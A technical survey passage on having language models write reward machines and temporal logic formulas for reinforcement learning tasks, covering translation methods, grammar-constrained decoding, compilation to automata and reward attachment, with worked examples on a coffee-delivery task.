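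In the task "Open both the drawer and the window", both objects start locked, and the prompt requires the model to include unlocking as a separate step. Each object therefore gets a machine with three states (locked, unlocked and open), two transitions forward, and two back in case the object is closed or locked again. The model writes eight transitions in total, and the product of the two machines has nine states. Writing the nine-state machine directly would take 24 transitions just for the steps on which only one object changes. In Parac and Ardon's tests on this task, a prompt for a single machine failed every time, while the split prompt always succeeded when the model had the reference propositions.

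Even small machines can have overlapping guards. In the "unlocked" state, the drawer's machine moves forward when the drawer is open and back when it is not unlocked, so both guards are true if the drawer is open but not unlocked. Parac and Ardon tell the model to use only the negated condition for a backward transition, and also to make all guards out of a state mutually exclusive. Both rules can hold only if the forward guard becomes "open and unlocked", which is the same fix as adding "and not d" to the coffee machine.

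Splitting doesn't help when the sub-goals constrain each other. One of the grid tasks, visiting all six objects with red before blue and blue before green, needs a single machine with ten states for progress and one for failure. A ban also has to stay in the main machine, and the prompt includes this as an explicit instruction. "Never step on a decoration" has no goal to reach, so a separate machine for it would never enter an accepting state, and a product that waited for every machine to accept would never finish.

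### Revising the first draft

Creus Castanyer and colleagues use two models in a loop. The generator writes a machine, and the critic, working from its own checklist, proposes changes. The critic's reply must end with one of two fixed phrases indicating whether changes are required. A second generator and critic then do the same for the Python labelling code, which must have a function with exactly the same name as each event in the machine. GPT-4o wrote all the machines except the 1,000 in their comparison of open models.

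A person can take the critic's place in any round, and the generator then receives the person's comment along with all earlier drafts and criticism. This happened for three of the seven groups of tasks that they list:

- In a task with a locked door, the first machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up. A person asked for one.
- In a maze of rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
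- In the Meta-World tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object and then leave it where it was. A person changed the sizes of the rewards but kept the events.

The automaton has no transition for a dropped key, and the "else" line hides this from any automatic test. Finding the omission takes a reader who knows that keys can be dropped. The other two problems concern rewards and were found in training or by judging what would help the agent learn.

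An ordinary program can reliably do some of the critic's checks, such as looking for unreachable states and checking the format. If the printed machine for the Minecraft-like game is the one the critic approved, the critic overlooked an undeclared state and three misplaced rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as a later improvement. A program can also give the generator a precise error message, such as "in u0, the label {c, d} satisfies two guards". The critic is more useful for questions about meaning, such as whether the sequence of states matches the mission.

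LARL-RM, a system by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, gets its corrections from the environment. It assumes that the environment already gives the right rewards but that nobody has written down the reward machine behind them. The agent learns that machine from its own experience, using the model's DFA as advice about which traces are worth considering. The DFA has no rewards. It counts as compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every trace whose last step earns a positive reward.

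As the agent acts, the system compares the agent's rewards with those its current reward machine predicts. Whenever they differ, the system stores the trace. A satisfiability solver then finds the smallest reward machine that fits all the stored traces and respects the DFA. If the DFA rejects a stored trace that earned a positive reward, the system adds the trace to the prompt and asks the language model for a new DFA. It does this only a limited number of times, then drops any incompatible DFA and learns without advice.

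In one driving example, the agent gets a reward for reaching the destination by any route. The model's first DFA also required it to pass through a particular intersection. Traces that took another route contradicted the DFA, and the next version left the intersection out. When the system kept an incompatible DFA instead of asking for a new one, learning could take longer than with no DFA at all.

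Compatibility allows a DFA to accept unsuccessful traces but not to reject successful ones. For the coffee task, a DFA that omitted the ban on decorations would still be compatible, though less helpful, because it would accept every successful trace along with some unsuccessful ones. A DFA that added a required visit to the mail room would be incompatible, because it would reject some successful traces.

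Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that their agent almost surely reaches an optimal policy, however bad the model's answers are, if episodes are long enough. Their bound on the length needed is large, at 4,320 steps per episode for a grid of 108 squares, a true reward machine with four states and DFAs of up to four states. The guarantee depends on the environment already supplying the correct reward, so the method speeds up learning (by 30 per cent in their two examples) but can't define a new task.

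### Describing the states in words

A model that writes an automaton can also explain what each state is for. Creus Castanyer and colleagues have it write an instruction for every state, such as "pick up a blue key". A text-embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The agent's policy receives these numbers along with its observation, so what it learns about picking up a blue key in one task carries over to other tasks with similar instructions.

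They tested this by training one agent on several grid-world tasks at once. With the machine's rewards but no descriptions, the agent struggled because it didn't know which sub-goal was active. With descriptions but no machine rewards, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With both, it still did well on ten tasks. In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third with familiar sub-goals, without further training.

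Alinejad and colleagues use the descriptions to help a new agent learn from several earlier tasks. For each state of the new automaton, they find the old automata's states with the most similar descriptions and weight each in proportion to its similarity. If the two best matches have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are two thirds and one third. The new agent then gets guidance from what the earlier agents learned in those states.

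This depends on describing states consistently. In the dungeon example, the state the agent enters after finding the key is described as "collect key", which is what the agent has just done. The instructions of Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead describe what the agent should do next. If one automaton followed the first convention and another the second, the matching would pair states that are one step apart.

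When a language model writes the automaton directly, it describes each state as it goes. A compiler that turns a formula into an automaton only numbers the states. A language model could describe the compiled states afterwards, but it would have to work out their meaning from the transitions.

### Rewards and guards

The systems use the freedom to put a reward on any transition very differently. Parac and Ardon fix the rewards in the prompt. An intermediate transition gives 0, completing the task gives 1, and undoing a completed task gives −1. An agent that opens a drawer, closes it and opens it again therefore gets a total of 1, the same as for opening it once. Creus Castanyer and colleagues let the model choose all the numbers, which led to the trouble with the Meta-World tasks. Alinejad and colleagues take only the automaton from the model and typically reward the agent for reaching an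 accepting state or for making progress.

A wrong machine does less harm when the agent has another source of reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the machine's rewards to those of the environment, so the agent is still rewarded for finishing the real task. Parac and Ardon, and Li and colleagues, train on the machine's rewards alone, so an error in the machine changes the task itself.

Li and colleagues mostly work with reward machines that people have written. Language models have a small part in an appendix, where OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 translate descriptions of reward functions into machines without any training for the environment. The paper's main contribution is a way to use the guards. From labelled recordings, the agent learns to estimate how close it is to making each proposition true and how close it is to making it false. For a guard that joins two conditions with "and",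 it takes the smaller of their estimates, and for one with "or", the larger. If the agent's estimate is 0.6 for c and 0.9 for "not d", its estimate for c & !d is 0.6. The agent earns small rewards for raising this value, so it gets feedback long before it reaches the coffee.

Without these estimates, their simulated robot earned no reward on any of its three tasks. But the rule for "and" can mislead. An agent may be close to coffee and close to an undecorated square when the only coffee nearby is on a decorated square. Parac and Ardon, who use the same rule, blame it for misleading rewards in two of their tasks. Automata compiled from formulas also have guards over propositions, so the technique works equally well for them. It doesn't work with opaque named events, because a program can't break them into propositions.

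The direct notation is simplest for rewards that accumulate. In one of Li and colleagues' robot tasks, the agent has to lift a red box and hold it up for as long as possible. If r means "the agent is holding up the red box", one state is enough, with a single transition back to itself, (u0, u0, r, 1), which gives a reward of 1 for every step the box is held up.

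## Having the model write a temporal logic formula

The model's formula for the coffee task is a single line, and a program can check its syntax almost instantly. But several formulas are reasonable translations of the sentence describing the task, and they reward different behaviour.

### From sentence to formula

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Replace each phrase that names a proposition with a placeholder, which researchers call lifting. "Fetch coffee, take it to the office, and never step on a decoration" becomes "prop1, prop2, and never prop3". A separate list records that prop1 stands for c, prop2 for o and prop3 for d.
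2. Translate the lifted sentence into a formula, such as F(prop1 ∧ F prop2) ∧ G ¬prop3.
3. Put the real propositions back, which gives F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d.
4. Parse the result: a program turns the text into a tree of operators and rejects it if it can't.

Lifting makes sentences from different settings look alike, so a translator trained on one setting needs fewer examples from the next. It also separates the problem of finding the propositions from the problem of getting the timing right. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 translated about 68 per cent of sentences correctly when they already contained placeholders, but only 48 per cent when they were instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions. The second set was a filtered and reworded version of the first,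 so other differences may have affected the scores, but finding the propositions probably accounts for much of the gap.

A general language model that lifts a sentence writes the whole sentence out again and may change it. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which the translation needed. The paper's system, GraFT, uses BERT, a much smaller language model that labels words instead of writing text. BERT gives each word a number, 0 if the word belongs to no proposition and n if it belongs to the nth. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the word "it" gets the same number as "asset", and "there" gets the same number as "24th avenue". The rest of the sentence stays as it was. On sentences with 11 to 15 propositions,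 BERT lifted at least 95 per cent correctly and GPT-4 about 70 per cent.

Even perfect lifting can remove information. In the coffee sentence, the order of the two errands comes from the word "it", because the agent can't take coffee anywhere before it has some. After lifting, only a comma separates prop1 from prop2, and a translator could reasonably conclude that the errands can be done in either order. With a short list of well-defined propositions, a person can avoid this by skipping the placeholders and giving a capable model the original sentence and the definitions of c, o and d.

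In the parsing step of *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a program checks that the formula obeys the syntax and that every proposition in it is on the list. If either check fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. These checks don't test the formula's meaning. If the model drops a pair of brackets and writes F c ∧ F o ∧ G ¬d, the formula still parses, but it accepts an agent that visits the office first and fetches the coffee afterwards.

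Much of this procedure goes back to three translators from 2023. NL2TL used a GPT model to lift the sentence, then used T5, a small model that turns one text into another, to write the formula. Lang2LTL also lifted first, with short descriptive names as placeholders, while nl2spec skipped lifting and used a large model to translate the requirement piece by piece. GraFT keeps NL2TL's two steps but changes how each works. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) no longer uses a model to generate text. Other work prompts newer and larger models.

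### Two formulas for the coffee task

The formula from the procedure above is formula A:

F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d

At some step the agent picks up coffee, and at that step or a later one it is at the office. At no step of the trace does it stand on a decoration. Formula B is another translation of the same sentence:

¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X(¬d U (o ∧ ¬d)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The part after X means that the agent avoids decorations until it reaches the office, and that the office square has no decoration either. The middle part means that the agent reaches the coffee one step before this begins. The outer "until" means that the agent must also avoid decorations on the way to the coffee.

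*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) formally defines U to include the current step, and F includes it too. A therefore accepts coffee and office at the same step, while in B, the X starts the search for the office at the next step.

φ U ψ does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ holds, so B has to repeat ¬d next to both c and o. The shorter formula ¬d U (c ∧ X(¬d U o)) would let the agent stand on a decoration while picking up the coffee. Writing c instead of c & !d as a guard in the automaton is the same mistake.

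| Trace | Formula A | Formula B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {c}, {}, {o} | true | true |
| {c}, {d}, {o} | false | false |
| {}, {c, o} | true | false |
| {c}, {o}, {d} | false | true |
| {o}, {c}, {o} | true | true |

In the third trace, the coffee machine is inside the office. In the fourth, the agent delivers the coffee and then steps on a decoration, and B is true because the ban ends with the delivery. The JSON machine in the previous section behaves the same way as B.

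These two choices are independent, so there are four formulas:

| | Ban ends at the delivery | Ban lasts for the whole trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee and office may coincide | ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U (o ∧ ¬d))) | F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d (formula A) |
| Office must come later | ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X(¬d U (o ∧ ¬d))) (formula B) | F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d |

The English sentence fits all four. "Take it to the office" suggests a journey, but someone whose coffee machine is in the office would probably accept coffee made there. "Never" suggests a ban that lasts the whole trace, though the person may mean only during the errand. In OfficeWorld, the choice between A and B doesn't matter if the episode ends at the delivery.

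If the episode continues after the delivery, A has a practical disadvantage, because it can be true at the delivery and become false ten steps later. The delivery then doesn't settle whether the agent has succeeded. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei et al., 2025), which plans robot routes from formulas, assumes that every task has a co-safe formula, meaning that any trace that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. B is co-safe, but A isn't because it contains G ¬d.

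The last row of the first table shows another ambiguity, since both formulas allow the agent to pass through the office before it has any coffee. That seems harmless for this errand. But "First disarm the alarm, then open the door" has the same pattern, and a robot could satisfy F(disarm ∧ F open) by opening the door, disarming the alarm and opening the door again. A strict reading needs another clause that forbids the second event before the first, here ¬open U disarm.

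Saha and colleagues argue that the strict reading is usually right when a sentence contains a word such as "first", since the writer presumably included the word for a reason. They found that two widely used benchmarks consistently label such sentences with the looser formula. From both, they removed every sentence for which the two readings give different formulas, which came to 60 pairs, or 31 per cent. A user who cares about the order should therefore state it explicitly, for example "don't open the door until you have disarmed the alarm".

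### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest technique is to give the model rules and a few sample translations. Bayat and colleagues' prompt lists the permitted operators and requires the model to keep proposition names unchanged and output only the formula. The system prompt of *LTLGuard* (2026) has similar rules and also requires propositions to be lowercase words, so that the model doesn't confuse a proposition named G or F with an operator. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the letters F, G and U instead of mathematical symbols, partly to keep the instructions simple.

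The prompts from Bayat and colleagues and from LTLGuard both ask for LTL, so a prompt for a reward machine should also say that the trace is finite. Saha and colleagues give the example φ ∧ G(φ → (X ¬φ ∧ X X φ)), which on infinite traces requires φ at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, because each occurrence of φ requires another one two steps later. Such cases were rare in the four benchmarks Saha and colleagues examined. The researchers removed only 5.7 per cent of the pairs, and that figure also includes pairs removed because the formula was wrong or trivial.

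Worked examples also teach the model how to read ambiguous words. One of the six examples in Bayat and colleagues' prompt pairs the sentence "Eventually prop_1 holds, and after that eventually prop_2 holds" with F(prop_1 & F(prop_2)). The words "after that" suggest a later step, but the formula allows both events at the same step. Another example translates "must never occur" with G and a negation. A model that copies these two patterns will write formula A for the coffee task. Changing the "after that" example to F(prop_1 & X F prop_2) would teach the model to require the office visit at a later step.

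The examples raised the success rate on Bayat and colleagues' benchmark by an average of only two percentage points across five models. A few examples also don't reliably convey a benchmark's conventions. In Saha and colleagues' tests, prompts with five examples gave the right formula for 76.5 per cent of one benchmark's sentences, and for 97.4 per cent after the researchers removed the sentences with ambiguous ordering. It is probably safer to state a convention as a rule, such as "'then' means at a strictly later step", than to rely on the model to infer it.

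### Decoding restricted by a grammar

A language model writes a formula one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The grammar of the formula rules out most of these tokens. After "F(c", for example, the formula can continue with "∧", "U" or a closing bracket, but not with "o" or "please". Grammar-restricted decoding removes the invalid tokens before the model chooses the next token.

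In GraFT, a parser follows the formula as it grows and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The system sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero. If z(v) is the score of token v, an allowed token gets the probability

exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over the allowed tokens u only. Suppose that after "F(c ∧" the model gives a probability of 0.5 to F, 0.3 to a closing bracket and 0.2 to o. A bracket can't follow "∧", so the system removes it and the other two rise to 0.71 and 0.29. At each position, between 1 and 20 tokens remain from a vocabulary of about 32,000.

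GraFT applies the same mask while training T5, which is less common. During training, the parser follows the correct formula instead of the model's own output. The loss at each position is −log of the probability of the correct token. The mask can only raise that probability, so it never increases the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34 if F is correct. The scores of forbidden tokens don't affect the masked loss, so training adjusts only the choice between tokens the mask allows.

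English and colleagues compared GraFT with NL2TL on three collections of sentences and formulas, called CW, GLTL and Navigation. The table gives the percentage of correct translations. For the last two rows, they trained each system on two of the collections and tested it on the third.

| Training data | System | CW | GLTL | Navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 examples | NL2TL | 93.0 | 83.8 | 80.4 |
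| 500 examples | GraFT | 97.7 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| 2,000 examples | NL2TL | 98.2 | 97.4 | 86.7 |
| 2,000 examples | GraFT | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Only the other two collections | NL2TL | 60.2 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| Only the other two collections | GraFT | 63.2 | 41.1 | 21.2 |

In the first four rows, NL2TL used GPT-4o-mini to lift the sentences. With GPT-4 it did better on Navigation, at 90.0 per cent after 2,000 examples, and slightly worse on the other two.

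The scores near 100 per cent are less impressive than they look. CW contains 2,130 sentences but only 39 different lifted formulas, so a model can learn nearly all the answers it will need. The last two rows are a better guide to performance in a new setting, and they show that GraFT failed on most GLTL and Navigation sentences. English and colleagues report an average gain of 14 points in their out-of-domain tests, but that figure includes scores on the collections each system had trained on. On only the collection each system had not seen in training, the average gain is 9 points.

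Part of GraFT's advantage comes from its better lifting. In a separate comparison, English and colleagues gave an ordinary T5 perfectly lifted sentences, and the grammar still improved accuracy by 0.9 to 42.1 points, depending on the benchmark and the amount of training data.

Constraining the model's decoding with a grammar guarantees a well-formed formula if the model finishes it. If the grammar also lists the propositions, the model can't invent new ones. But the formula can still have the wrong meaning, since the grammar allows G d (always d) as well as G ¬d (never d), and c U ¬d as well as ¬d U c. The technique requires control over the decoding step, so it suits models that people run themselves better than models they reach through a company's website.

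### Known patterns with slots to fill

Most instructions to robots combine a few recurring requirements, such as "visit this place", "avoid that one" or "keep patrolling these". Researchers in software verification and robotics have collected these patterns and written a formula with empty slots for each. The model can then translate an instruction by identifying which patterns it contains and which propositions go into the slots.

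Schön and colleagues use a classifier for this. It reads an instruction along with a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. For the coffee task, four questions are enough:

- Does the sentence ask for a visit? Yes.
- Which propositions must the agent reach, and in what order? c, then o.
- Does the sentence ask the agent to avoid something? Yes.
- What? d.

The visit pattern has the formula F τ, where τ is a sequence of steps. For c followed by o, it becomes F(c ∧ F o). The avoid pattern becomes G ¬d. A program joins the two with "and" to get formula A. No combination of answers can produce a malformed formula.

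Asking the questions one by one would require a run of the model for each, so Schön and colleagues modify the classifier to read the instruction once and answer all the questions together. Their catalogue for one robot has 76 questions with fixed options, plus the questions about places and objects. On a laptop, the system took 0.055 seconds per instruction. The most accurate language model they had fine-tuned for the same laptop was equally accurate but took 0.26 seconds.

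The catalogue limits what the translator can express. Schön and colleagues split the translator's accuracy into two factors, the share of intended formulas that the catalogue can produce and the share of those that the classifier gets right. For that robot, the catalogue covered 674 of 678 reference formulas, or 99.4 per cent, and overall accuracy was 80.0 per cent. The classifier therefore got 80.0 / 99.4, or about 80.5 per cent, of the covered formulas right, so nearly all the errors came from the classifier rather than from missing patterns. Coverage was so high partly because they had looked at the reference formulas before designing the catalogue, which a new user could not do.

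Formula B is outside the catalogue because none of the patterns contains X, and no formula without X can express B. Repeating a step of a trace immediately after itself doesn't change the truth value of a formula built only from F, G, U and the ordinary logical operators. But B is false on the trace {c, o} and true on {c, o}, {c, o}, where the agent can collect the coffee at the first step and deliver it at the second. The same limit applies to any translator that uses only F, G and U as temporal operators. Such a translator can still end the ban at the delivery with the top-left formula in the table of four, but that formula has one "until" inside another, and no pattern in the catalogue does.

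For sentences that no catalogue anticipates, Schön and colleagues build the formula's tree from the top down. At each open position, the classifier chooses an operator or a proposition, and each operator opens as many new positions as it needs. Formula A takes five rounds:

1. ∧
2. F and G
3. ∧ and ¬
4. c, F and d
5. o

Formula B takes eight. At the sixteenth level the classifier may choose only propositions, so the process always ends with a complete formula. A wrong choice near the top affects everything below it. The classifier also fills each position in a round without using its answers for the others. In F c ∧ F o, for example, it could put c in both slots, unless it has learned from its training data which proposition goes on the left.

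Larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did better than this system on all three of Schön and colleagues' benchmarks, but those two models run in remote data centres. The pattern technique is therefore most useful for a robot that has to translate instructions without a network connection. Speed matters little for a reward machine that someone writes once at a desk, but the catalogue has another advantage there, because a person can decide in advance what "then" and "avoid" mean and every translation will follow that decision.

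### Code that builds the formula

Language models have seen far more Python than temporal logic. Rabiei and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o write a short Python program that builds the formula from ready-made functions, one for each operator. A first prompt replaces the objects in the instruction with identifiers from the robot's map, which is a form of lifting. A second prompt shows the names of the available functions, gives several solved examples and asks for a function that returns the formula. For the coffee task, a correct reply could be:

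```python
def coffee_task():
    # The agent gets coffee and is then at the office.
    # It must avoid decorations throughout.
    coffee = ap("c")
    office = ap("o")
    decoration = ap("d")
    deliver = ltl_eventually(ltl_and(coffee, ltl_eventually(office)))
    avoid = ltl_always(ltl_not(decoration))
    return ltl_and(deliver, avoid)
```

Running this program produces formula A in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and needs no brackets: & F & c F o G ! d. The functions assemble the text, so the model can't leave out an operand without causing a Python error. If the program fails, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. The functions in the prompt include "eventually", "always" and "until" but not "next", so here too the model can write A but not B. Adding a "next" function would remove this limit.

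The model can also write the formula's tree of operators as JSON. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose formulas contain measurements and time limits. A requirement may include 10,000 feet and half an hour where the formula needs 3,048 metres and 1,800 seconds, so the model calls small programs to convert the units. A coffee task with a deadline would need a similar conversion from minutes to steps.

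Rabiei and colleagues tested their code method on 45 robot tasks against an earlier system from their group that asks the model for the formula directly. The difference was clearest on 15 tasks that required several visits or a precise order. With GPT-4o, the code method succeeded on all 15 and the direct method on 7. Of the direct method's 8 failures, 2 were syntax errors and 6 were valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

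Part of the advantage came from having the model explain the instruction in a comment before writing the code. Without that explanation, the success rate on the same 15 tasks fell from 100 to 60 per cent, not far above the direct method's 47 per cent. In the direct method, the model writes only a single line, and the prompts of Bayat and colleagues and of LTLGuard likewise forbid any explanation. The exact percentages are unreliable with only 15 tasks, but it seems sensible to let the model explain the order of events before it writes the formula, whatever notation the formula uses, and to have a program extract the formula from the reply.

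With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the direct method produced invalid formulas on 9 of these 15 tasks, wrong ones on 4, and succeeded on 2. The code method produced no invalid formulas, but it produced wrong ones on 11 tasks and succeeded on 4. Writing code mostly replaced syntax errors, which a parser catches, with errors of meaning that a parser misses.

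## Compiling the formula and attaching rewards

Once the language model has written a formula that parses, ordinary programs compile it into a DFA and attach rewards to the DFA. Compilation rarely introduces errors. But attaching rewards requires choices that the formula doesn't specify, so a good formula can still yield a bad reward machine.

### Formula progression

One way to compile a formula is formula progression, which goes back to work by Bacchus and Kabanza in 1996. It reads one label and rewrites the formula into a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, list the basic rules, and those for F and G follow from them:

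- A proposition becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it isn't.
- For "not", "and" and "or", each part progresses separately.
- X φ becomes φ. On a finite trace there must also be a next step.
- F φ becomes (φ progressed) ∨ F φ, because φ either holds from this step or has yet to happen.
- G φ becomes (φ progressed) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ progressed) ∨ ((φ progressed) ∧ φ U ψ).

Formula A is F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d. If the first label is {c}, then in the left half c becomes "true" and F o becomes "false ∨ F o", which is F o. The left half is therefore F o ∨ F(c ∧ F o), which simplifies to F o because any trace that satisfies F(c ∧ F o) also satisfies F o. In the right half, ¬d becomes "true", which leaves G ¬d. After the coffee, the remaining formula is F o ∧ G ¬d, so the agent must reach the office and never step on a decoration.

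The label {o} reduces F o ∧ G ¬d to G ¬d. Any label that contains d turns the whole formula into "false", which stays "false" whatever follows. No other formulas appear, so the automaton has four states. The names u0 to u3 below match those in the JSON machine for the same task.

| Label | u0: A | u1: F o ∧ G ¬d | u2: G ¬d | u3: false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {} | u0 | u1 | u2 | u3 |
| {c} | u1 | u1 | u2 | u3 |
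| {o} | u0 | u2 | u2 | u3 |
| {c, o} | u2 | u2 | u2 | u3 |
| {d} | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 |
| {c, d} | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 |
| {o, d} | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 |
| {c, o, d} | u3 | u3 | u3 | u3 |

A state is accepting if its remaining formula holds when the trace ends there. At that point, an F that is still unsatisfied is false, and a G that has not been violated is true. Only u2 is accepting, since u0 and u1 both contain an unsatisfied F. On the trace {c}, {}, {o}, the automaton goes through u1, u1 and u2 and accepts. On {c}, {o}, {d}, it goes through u1, u2 and u3 and rejects.

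Formula B, in which the ban ends at the delivery and the office visit must come after the coffee, also compiles to four states. Its table differs from this one in five entries. The label {c, o} leads from u0 to u1 instead of u2, and the four labels with d no longer lead out of u2, because the remaining formula there is "true". These entries cause two of the reward problems described below.

Progression may never stop if the program doesn't simplify formulas. A second {c} would turn F o ∨ F(c ∧ F o) into F o ∨ F o ∨ F(c ∧ F o), a third would add another F o, and the list of states would grow forever. Duret-Lutz and colleagues merge formulas that are equivalent by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone, which is enough to keep the list finite. These rules can't show that F(c ∧ F o) implies F o, so their program would keep the longer formula as the name of u1, but the automaton would still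 have four states.

### What the compiler guarantees

Two current tools for compiling formulas are Spot, a C++ library for temporal logic and automata, and Lydia. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) describes two older methods. One rewrites the LTLf formula as an LTL formula, uses Spot to build an automaton for infinite traces, and trims that to a DFA. The other translates the formula into first-order logic, from which the tool MONA builds an automaton. Lydia, which is among the best-performing LTLf compilers according to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), still uses MONA to store, combine and minimise its automata.

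Spot can now build the DFA directly. Its LTLf tool, which *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends, puts acceptance on transitions rather than states. This suits reward machines, which also put their rewards on transitions. Spot stores the transitions as a diagram of yes-or-no tests in which states share identical parts, because a table with one row per label would be huge with many propositions. For formula A, the diagram needs five tests instead of 32 table entries. It tests d first. If d is false, u0 tests c and then o, and u1 goes straight to the same test of o.

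Whichever method it uses, a correct compiler produces a complete, deterministic automaton, in which each state has exactly one next state for every label, and the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Duret-Lutz and colleagues prove this equivalence between automaton and formula for their construction, which covers a large class of formulas on infinite traces that includes A. Most tools also minimise the automaton. The smallest DFA for a task is unique apart from the names of its states, so two formulas with the same meaning, such as F(f ∧ F ¬f) and F(f ∧ X ¬f) for the freezer, give the same machine after minimisation.

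These guarantees hold for wrong formulas too. If the language model drops the brackets and writes F c ∧ F o ∧ G ¬d, the compiler still returns a complete and deterministic automaton, with nothing in the output to mark the mistake. The automaton has five states, including one for an agent that has been to the office but has no coffee.

Compilation can also take too long, though this is unlikely for errands. The program in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses Spot for this step and had 300 seconds for each of 1,145 specifications from a synthesis competition. It ran out of time while building the automata for 30 of them (2.6 per cent).

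An agent can avoid building the whole automaton by progressing the formula as it acts. Pannacci and colleagues train agents this way, giving the policy the remaining formula along with the observation. If the task is to visit six places in any order and the agent visits them one at a time, it reaches at most 7 of the automaton's 64 states in an episode. However, shaping methods that compute a value for every state, like those described below, need the full automaton.

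### From a verdict to rewards

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward at every step. Camacho and colleagues (2019) therefore specify rewards as pairs (r : φ), each made of a reward value and a formula. At each step, the agent receives r for every formula φ that the trace so far satisfies. The construction compiles each formula into its own DFA and runs the DFAs in parallel. The reward for each transition is the sum of the values r whose DFAs are in an accepting state after it.

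For the single pair (1 : A), this rule puts a reward on seven of the 32 entries in the table. Three are deliveries ({o} and {c, o} from u1, and {c, o} from u0), and the other four are the labels without d in u2. After the delivery, the trace continues to satisfy A at every step until the agent touches a decoration, so the agent receives 1 each time, even if it does nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the moment of delivery is 10 instead of 1 if the episode never ends.

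Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding the clause G(c → G(o ↔ last)) to their formula, where "last" holds only at the final step. Once the agent has coffee, it must be at the office at the last step and at no other. At the delivery, the current step is the last one so far, so the clause holds. One step later, the office visit is no longer at the last step, so the clause fails permanently and the rewards stop.

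They also give a version in the backward-looking logic, which requires that the agent has avoided decorations so far, is at the office now, has had coffee, and was never at the office with coffee before. This version is easier to follow because it directly states what must have happened for the agent to get the reward at each step. A language model may write better reward formulas in this logic when the reward depends on such a history, though it has probably seen fewer examples of the logic.

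The repeated reward is easy to overlook because it doesn't occur if the episode ends at the delivery. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the formula in an environment where the episode continues.

### Several formulas in one machine

A bonus for picking up the coffee needs a formula that is true only at the first pickup. The formula (¬c U (c ∧ last)) ∧ G ¬d is true when the agent picks up coffee for the first time at the last step so far and has avoided decorations. The specification then pairs Camacho and colleagues' full formula with a reward of 1 and the bonus formula with a reward of 0.1. The formulas' DFAs have four and three states, so their product has up to 12, of which the agent can reach six.

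Most of these states serve no purpose. For example, the product distinguishes an agent that picked up its coffee at this step from one that did so earlier, although both will get the same rewards from now on. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, remove such distinctions. A transducer is an automaton that produces output as it reads, so a reward machine is one example. They turn each pair into a transducer, add the transducers together, and minimise the sum as a single machine. For the coffee task, three states remain:

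| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no coffee | {} or {o} | no coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | {c} | has coffee | 0.1 |
| no coffee | {c, o} | finished | 1.1 |
| no coffee | any with d | finished | 0 |
| has coffee | {} or {c} | has coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | {o} or {c, o} | finished | 1 |
| has coffee | any with d | finished | 0 |
| finished | any | finished | 0 |

The "finished" state covers both success and failure, because neither leads to further reward. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the merged machine is never larger than the product. In one family of n formulas they construct, the product grows at least as fast as n!, while the merged machine grows only in proportion to n. An ordinary reward that depends only on the latest step compiles to a single state.

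Merging removes the record of which formula produced the reward and, in this example, of whether the agent delivered the coffee or broke a decoration. The agent can learn without this information, but a programmer who wants to log successes, or end the episode only on failure, would have to keep the separate automata.

### When the reward comes before the verdict

Suppose the episode continues after the delivery and the machine gives a reward of 1 only when it first enters u2. On the trace {c}, {o}, {d}, the agent receives 1 for the delivery and then steps on a decoration. Formula A is false on this trace, but the agent keeps the reward. The agent also has no incentive to avoid decorations on its way back, because every transition out of u2 gives a reward of 0.

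There are several remedies, and which one is best depends on what the person meant by "never":

- **End the episode at the delivery.** This is the simplest choice, but it gives up the ban on decorations afterwards.
- **Pay at the end of the episode.** The reward then matches the formula's verdict exactly, but it arrives late. If 50 steps follow the delivery, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the reward to about 0.005 as seen from the delivery.
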